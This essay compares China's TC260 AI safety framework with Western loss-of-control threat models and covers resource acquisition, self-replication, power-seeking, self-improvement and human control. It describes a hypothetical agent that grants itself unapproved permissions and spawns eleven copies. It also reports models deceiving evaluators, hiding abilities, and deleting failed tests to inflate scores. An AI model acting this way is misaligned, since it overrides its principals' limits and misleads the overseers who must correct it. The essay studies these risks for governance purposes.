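Defenders of the framework can answer that Chinese regulators often use texts that are not legally binding. Wen called version 3.0 a ruler for measuring companies. The Legal 500 says recommended national standards are used the same way. They are voluntary, but regulators and companies widely consult them to judge whether a company is obeying the law. China issued 27 national standards on AI in 2025. Tang described how the process could continue, with user organisations and security firms agreeing on a standard for their own group that may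 later become an industry or national standard.

TC260's plans can become binding rules. Its early plans for standards included the labelling of AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard now sets out how companies must do it. The requirement that people keep the final decision is at an earlier stage. It appeared in version 2.0 and, eight months later, in guidelines from three government bodies. The CAC oversaw version 2.0 and helped issue the guidelines, though the resemblance does not prove that the officials copied TC260.

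This answer is most convincing for measures that an inspector can check, such as whether a bank records each payment, whether an employee approved it and whether the agent's access ends when someone revokes it. The June guide from CAICT and Xinhua already proposes checking such measures through document reviews, configuration checks and simulated break-ins. Inspectors cannot yet tell as easily whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a standard that required them to do so would depend on tests that researchers are still trying to develop.

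## Where the Chinese and Western accounts agree and differ

Neither Chinese inspectors nor Western laboratories can reliably tell when a model is hiding what it can do. Chinese and Western accounts of how people might lose control of AI are most similar on resource acquisition. Both use the term "power-seeking", but with largely different meanings.

### The four dangers side by side

Western researchers disagree among themselves, so for each danger the table gives the threat model they have worked out in most detail. The Chinese wording comes from version 3.0 if TC260 describes the danger in that version's preface or passages on models, and from version 2.0 if not.

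| Danger | Chinese wording and version | Nearest Western threat model | Cause each gives | Evidence each asks for | What each says should follow | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | 3.0, section 2.1.1(d): a model takes permissions and outside resources without authorisation | Omohundro's chess robot | China: finishing a task. West: the same, for almost any goal | China: repeated tests, traceable records. West: counts of bad runs, replays of incidents | China: limited permissions, human approval. West: isolation, live monitoring, better training | Close |
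| Self-replication | 2.0: "self-replicating" | METR's rogue replication | China: a sudden leap in intelligence. West: survival, profit or a criminal's order | China: none named. West: tests of each step and of the whole chain | China: circuit breakers, one-click control. West: protection of model files | Partial |
| Power-seeking | 2.0: "seeking external power" | Turner and colleagues' theorem | China: a sudden leap. West: having more options helps with most goals | China: none named. West: sabotage tests, study of a model's internal activity | China: people keep the final decision. West: training and monitoring that can catch hidden aims | Only verbal |
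| Recursive self-improvement | 3.0, preface: a self-accelerating trend | Good's intelligence explosion, in the form Clark and Favaro gave it | China: models learn and improve by themselves. West: AI does AI research | China: attention to speed and direction, no measure. West: the pace of progress, AI's share of the research | China: vigilance. West: outside evaluators, limits on pace | Partial |

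The Chinese and Western accounts agree closely on resource acquisition because TC260 and Omohundro both think an ordinary task is enough to cause it. A security team relying on either account alone would look for an agent with more access than anyone gave it.

The Chinese and Western accounts mean the same act by self-replication, but version 2.0 of the framework gives the wrong cause. TC260 placed it after a sudden leap in intelligence. Months earlier, the Fudan researchers had reported that even a small model could copy itself with some help from them, so copying did not need such a leap, although surviving afterwards might.

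*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a loss-of-control event in which an AI evades its creators and acquires resources "to replicate itself and amass power". In this account, resources make copying possible and copying leads to power, so a defender who cuts off the resources stops the rest. The paper credits TC260 with acknowledging this threat model, which is generous because versions 1.0 and 2.0 of TC260's framework listed the same acts without connecting them.

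The Chinese and Western accounts both describe power-seeking, but they mean different things by "power". In the theorem, power is the ability to reach many outcomes, while *quanli*, the word in version 2.0, means official authority. An AI system with ten thousand idle servers that nobody depends on would have a great deal of power in the theorem's sense but no official authority.

TC260 and Anthropic describe the same self-improvement loop, and by September 2026 both said it had begun. Anthropic tied its warning to measurements and to a plan for slowing down. TC260 asks people to pay attention but doesn't say what to measure or what pace would be too fast.

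### One agent under two systems

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on computing, and a manager tells an agent to cut the bill by a fifth. The agent finds that idle servers waste the most money, but its account doesn't have permission to switch them off. The account can open the tool that assigns permissions, so the agent gives itself that permission. It then starts eleven copies of itself, one for each of the other departments, to save money faster. A month later the bill is $79,000, including $2,000 for running the copies. The manager is delighted, but nobody approved the new permission or the copies.

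The table shows what would apply, along with two variants in which the agent goes further. The thresholds come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

| What the agent does | Provision in version 3.0 | What Chinese guidance asks for | OpenAI's threshold | What the threshold requires |
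|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives itself access rights | 2.1.1(d), and 2.2.1(a) because the company gave the account too much access | Human approval, permissions that fit the task | Cybersecurity, if the model can break into reasonably well-defended systems | Safeguards before release, whatever this agent does later |
| Starts copies on the company's servers | 2.1.1(d) for the computing power; no entry there or in 2.2.1 names copying | A separate identity for each agent | None; replication is a research topic | Further study, with no hold on release |
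| Variant: sends its own model files abroad | 2.1.4(a), which covers stolen model weights | Stronger protection of weights | None for the act itself | Security controls for any model rated High |
| Variant: trains a cheaper successor | The preface; no numbered entry | Vigilance | AI self-improvement, if the model speeds up research enough | Stronger security at High, safeguards during development at Critical |

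Chinese guidance deals better with the original case. According to CCTV News, version 3.0 recommends mandatory human approval for key decisions, a unique identity and credentials for each agent, and permissions based on what each agent needs. An approval step would have stopped the agent at the access-rights tool. Unique identities would have exposed its copies, because a copy without credentials could not have logged in, and if the copies had used the original's credentials, the records would have shown one agent working in twelve departments at once. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, told CCTV that identities also help investigators trace which agents took part in solving a problem.

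All of this is voluntary, and an inspector would be unlikely to visit if the manager ignored the advice. The company would probably get a modest grade because its agent does internal office work for one firm, so only the agent's intelligence would count as high.

A capability threshold would hardly apply to this event, because it concerns what a model can do rather than what one agent did on one occasion. Opening an unlocked tool takes no hacking skill. If the model could also break into defended systems, OpenAI would already have had to put safeguards in place at release. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 comes a little closer to covering the event. It includes a level for models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the developer can't rule out a serious loss of human control, and it proposes automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning as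 a response. That would be relevant if the agent had hidden the copies from its manager.

The case also depends on the type of model. If the model is closed, the "copies" are extra sessions on the developer's computers, and the developer can end them all at once. But each copy of an open-weight model could include the model itself, and it would keep running after the company's relationship with its supplier had broken down.

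*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a comparison by the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, proposes that companies everywhere report critical incidents within about 72 hours. Its definition would include model weights that leave without authorisation and behaviour outside intended limits, so the agent's access rights and copies might qualify even though they saved money. New York's RAISE Act already sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and GCSP notes that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

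### Why a model would do it

With version 3.0, the two sides moved closer on causes. TC260 now explains resource acquisition much as Omohundro did.

The remaining gap concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model might behave well in training to protect a different goal of its own. TC260 describes models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, but as a way to finish a task or get a better result. A deceptively aligned model would still have reason to lie after a test, unlike one that lies only to pass it, so its developers could not rely on its good record. The 2026 incidents fit TC260's explanation better, since nobody has shown that the models kept a hidden aim after the task. Chinese experts have still considered the other possibility. Concordia AI reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) listed "alignment resistance" as a frontier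 risk in a late 2025 report.

Zeng offers a cause of overstepping that appears in neither account. In the CCTV News interview, Zeng said that people sometimes solve problems by unethical means, that the internet contains many examples, and that AI has learned from them without enough correction. If so, overstepping is partly imitation, and developers could reduce it by filtering out the examples or by teaching the model more clearly what it must not do. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, would take other people's computers even if it had never read about theft. Both explanations can be true of one agent, but researchers could test them against each other by training on cleaner data, which should reduce imitation but not the behavior Omohundro describes.

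Ma Xingjun, who researches safe self-improvement at Fudan University, has seen a version of the problem in the laboratory. In *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026), an article in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, he says that AI sometimes changes the criteria for success and then reports the task as finished. For instance, a model that passes 70 of 100 tests could raise its score to 82 per cent by deleting 15 of the tests it failed, without learning anything. A model that used this method to improve its successors would produce worse models with excellent scores. Ma's observation supports TC260's account of the cause and Clark and Favaro's account of the consequence.

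In 2024 and 2025, self-awareness looked like a large difference between the Chinese and Western accounts. TC260 listed it in the first two versions of its framework, while Western theorists had built their arguments so that they did not depend on it. The Chinese position has since shifted. CAICT's 2025 report still treated self-awareness as a frontier risk and cited AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language, which is weak evidence because two programs can exchange compressed signals without being aware of anything. A year later, Hu Naying of CAICT wrote in the Xinhua commentary that behaviour resembling deception does not prove humanlike intent but can still do real harm, a view most Western safety researchers could accept.

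### Thresholds and grades

Western laboratories assess what a model can do, while TC260 also considers where people use it and how many of them do. If a developer gives a model to fifty testers in March and forty million customers in June, its risk grade goes up even though its abilities haven't changed.

Much of this contrast comes from comparing different kinds of document. A laboratory's policy covers a few models that the company built and whose release it can delay. TC260 writes for hospitals, banks and ordinary users as well as developers, and a hospital can't retrain the model it rents, only decide what to use it for. A fairer comparison is with a Western document that does the same job, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Like TC260's framework, it is voluntary, is written for organisations of every kind and has no capability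 threshold. It leaves organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate.

Chinese researchers also use thresholds when they write the kind of policy a laboratory needs. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for advanced models, with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a developer should not cross.

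Genre explains only part of the difference, since a government can write thresholds into its rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations, regardless of how many users it has. Hu mentions the European approach and wants China to manage models by their capability and potential harm. That would drop scale of use as a separate factor and cover powerful models that are still in the laboratory. Hu also writes that all countries are still working out where the risk thresholds lie, and the same is true of the Western laboratories.

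It might be easier to agree on a threshold for harm than on one for model capability. The emergency-response paper sets its threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage, and finds this consistent with the top tier of China's national plan for natural disasters and with California's Senate Bill 53. It also quotes TC260's request for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. The paper dates from November 2025, so TC260 made this request before repeating it in version 3.0.

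### Whether to stop

TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and its principles do not specify when a developer should stop. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gave the bluntest version of the underlying view when Cao asked about the summer's incidents, saying that in the age of AI, failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity. Xiao added that development that ignores safety will be hard to sustain, because a serious accident could weaken public trust. In the television interview that 华侨网 reprinted, Wen Yuheng similarly argued that safety rules do not hold innovation back, because innovation without safety is more destructive.

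Western companies don't want a pause either. Amodei wants to slow the frontier but has called a pause undesirable. According to The Paper's article, OpenAI stated on 22 September that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened and that nobody should pursue it unless they could do so safely. President Trump wants to win. Americans disagree with each other about speed at least as much as Washington disagrees with Beijing.

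Chinese experts also differ over the remedy. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner like Bengio and Hinton, led the paper with them, and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua also signed it. The paper asks governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems if they show worrying abilities. These Chinese scientists endorsed this stronger remedy four months before TC260 published version 1.0, and TC260 has not included it in the principles of version 3.0.

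Ma is less alarmed, and thinks that AI is still a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated, but that without clear limits people might end up with very capable agents that nobody can effectively restrain. According to Thorbecke, Beijing has been less patient with the American warnings and has dismissed some as "fearmongering". Much of that reaction was to the proposal that China should stay behind while everyone slowed down. Nobody has yet offered Chinese officials a slowdown that treats both countries alike, and the reaction is weaker evidence of what they would think of one.

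The Chinese and Western accounts do differ, but less than headlines suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI have each named a condition under which AI development should slow down or stop, and TC260 has not. Naming a condition does not guarantee that either company would respect it.

### Who stays in control

"Human control" can mean control by different people or groups. TC260 wants AI to remain under the control of *renlei*, humankind, while the May guidelines give an agent's user the final say over its decisions. CCTV News, describing version 3.0, assigns supervision to the government and the main responsibility to companies.

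Control by the user and control by the state usually go together, but they can conflict, as when a customer wants a trading agent to keep running and a regulator wants it shut down. A human decides in either case, so the principle on preventing loss of control does not settle whose decision should prevail. Section 1.1 favours the regulator because it calls for prompt action against risks to the public interest and national security. An agent that obeyed only its user could satisfy the May guidelines and still worry the state.

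Western definitions have the same gap. The American think tank that proposed the warning levels defines loss of control from the point of view of a system's operator. The threat from American models that State Security Minister Chen Yixin described in September would therefore not count if the models obeyed their operators. Amodei has the reverse worry, since he wants democratic countries to keep their lead over China. The Chinese and American governments would both accept that AI must remain under human control, but each would be alarmed if the people in control were on the other side.

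The distinction is hard for outsiders to make. The security scholar Shao Pengming told Cao that investigators of an ordinary cyberattack can look for a human motive in the traces, but that an accident is difficult to tell from sabotage when an agent acts without instructions. Shao also doubts that current rules make clear who is responsible, since the developer, the tester, the company that deployed the agent and its user may all have contributed. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers during a test exercise, the company could truthfully say it had lost control, but officials in Beijing would have little reason to believe it.

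This disagreement is about who should hold power over a strong technology, so neither better wording nor a shared definition of loss of control can resolve it.

### Closed models, open models and chips

In section 2.1.1(b), TC260 criticizes closed models as hard to audit and says flaws in open models can't be fixed in every copy. It adds that users can't adjust closed models' safety rules, which don't distinguish well between situations. Hugging Face may have encountered this last problem when tightly restricted American models proved less useful for investigating its break-in.

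Western researchers would recognise all of these faults, but they and their Chinese colleagues disagree about which to fix first, partly because their industries differ. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, and The Straits Times reports that they promote these models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify them. The leading American models are closed, and Amodei proposes checking them by placing outside evaluators inside the company. China has not proposed this. Its standards provide for outside bodies and researchers to audit open models, which works well for models that anyone can download but badly for those a laboratory has not released. Amodei's proposal covers more of the danger here, since the worst-behaved models of 2026 included unreleased ones.

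Zeng would partly agree with Amodei. In the CCTV News interview, Zeng said that self-regulation by companies is certainly not enough and called for neutral monitoring bodies between companies and governments.

The sharpest conflict is over chips, because TC260 lists as a safety risk the kind of export controls that Amodei recommends for safety. A factory whose robots depend on a foreign chip might be unable to replace a faulty one, which is a safety problem in the ordinary sense. Amodei is concerned with the extra time that a larger American lead would provide. Both claims could be right, because they concern different harms, but no policy can satisfy both. The type of document makes no difference here, because TC260 and Amodei are both telling governments what to do about trade.

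TC260 objects to controls that "individual countries" impose unilaterally. China introduced new export controls on AI in October, so its government does not object to such controls in general.

### Convergence or borrowed language?

The Chinese and Western texts may sound so similar because researchers in China and the West studied the same kind of AI system and found the same problem. Or Chinese drafters may have borrowed the vocabulary of an international debate for a policy based on the view that AI is manageable. CNA wrote in its introduction to an article on China's preparations that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", while Americans debate whether it could threaten humanity.

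The vocabulary was available before version 1.0 appeared. In March 2024, six months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. They held that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. These red lines cover two of the three dangers in TC260's first sentence. The timing does not prove that the drafters copied them, but it makes independent discovery unlikely. Tsinghua CISS found as late as 2025 that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI, as one would expect if policymakers adopted the term before scholars had defined it.

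Yet Chinese scientists had helped to write this language, so TC260 may have been borrowing from its own country's experts. The collaboration has continued. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk, and the first edition, in 2025, had drawn on researchers from both China and the West. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University head the contributors to a safety and governance programme of 世界互联网大会, the World Internet Conference, alongside people from Alibaba Cloud, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several German universities. These lists of contributors show that the experts talk to each other, but not that governments take their advice.

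Outsiders who hope for agreement can read too much into the shared words. MIRI, a US institute that campaigns for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, states in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that President Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". The line it quotes as proof calls for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Xinhua's report of the speech uses *shikong* for "loss of control", and that word is too broad to prove that Xi meant an escape.

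TC260 took the language of at least one principle, section 1.5 of version 3.0, from President Xi rather than from a San Francisco laboratory. In a passage MIRI quotes, Xi asked for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to strengthen the line of security and prevent abuse. Section 1.5, which came two months later, contains the same list in the same order.

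A better way to choose between the readings is to check whether the text changes when the evidence does, since borrowed phrases tend to stay the same. The sentence on resources, copying and power barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even though the Fudan experiments appeared in between, which is evidence of borrowing. The passage on resource acquisition did change in version 3.0, where TC260 gave a new cause, dropped the reference to a leap and cited cases. Most of the known cases came from American companies' own disclosures, so TC260 was partly borrowing evidence this time. But CAICT has since got advanced models to overstep their authority in its own tests, so a Chinese institute now has evidence of its own. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who attended meetings around the UN General Assembly in September, told CCTV News that the demand for human control had become more concrete because people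 could now investigate real cases of risks they had once explored through scenarios.

Convergence explains the agreement on resource acquisition better than borrowing does. But borrowing explains the wording on self-replication and power-seeking in the framework's first two versions at least as well as convergence. Self-improvement is harder to classify because TC260 asserts the trend without evidence that a reader could trace to Chinese or Western sources.

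The view that AI is governable is weaker evidence against convergence than CNA's contrast implies. Zeng thinks that good sandboxes and outside supervision would prevent most overstepping, and that AI will stay under control if people guard against the risks in time. Amodei also believes that people can manage the danger, given a year or two more. Those who doubt this, such as Coxon, are a minority in both countries' published debates. TC260 differs from Yao and the other scientists who wrote with Bengio in that the scientists planned for the case in which safeguards fail to keep up.

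The two countries can cooperate without settling this question first. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data and security, argues in the column *Thought for the week* that runaway AI development would not serve China's interests either, and points to Chen's call for "healthy and orderly" development. A Chinese state security minister who fears American models and an American executive who fears Chinese ones would both benefit from early warning that an AI agent had escaped its test environment. Thorbecke proposes direct channels through which companies and researchers in the two countries could share such information, which would be useful even if the two sides disagreed on what *shikong* means.
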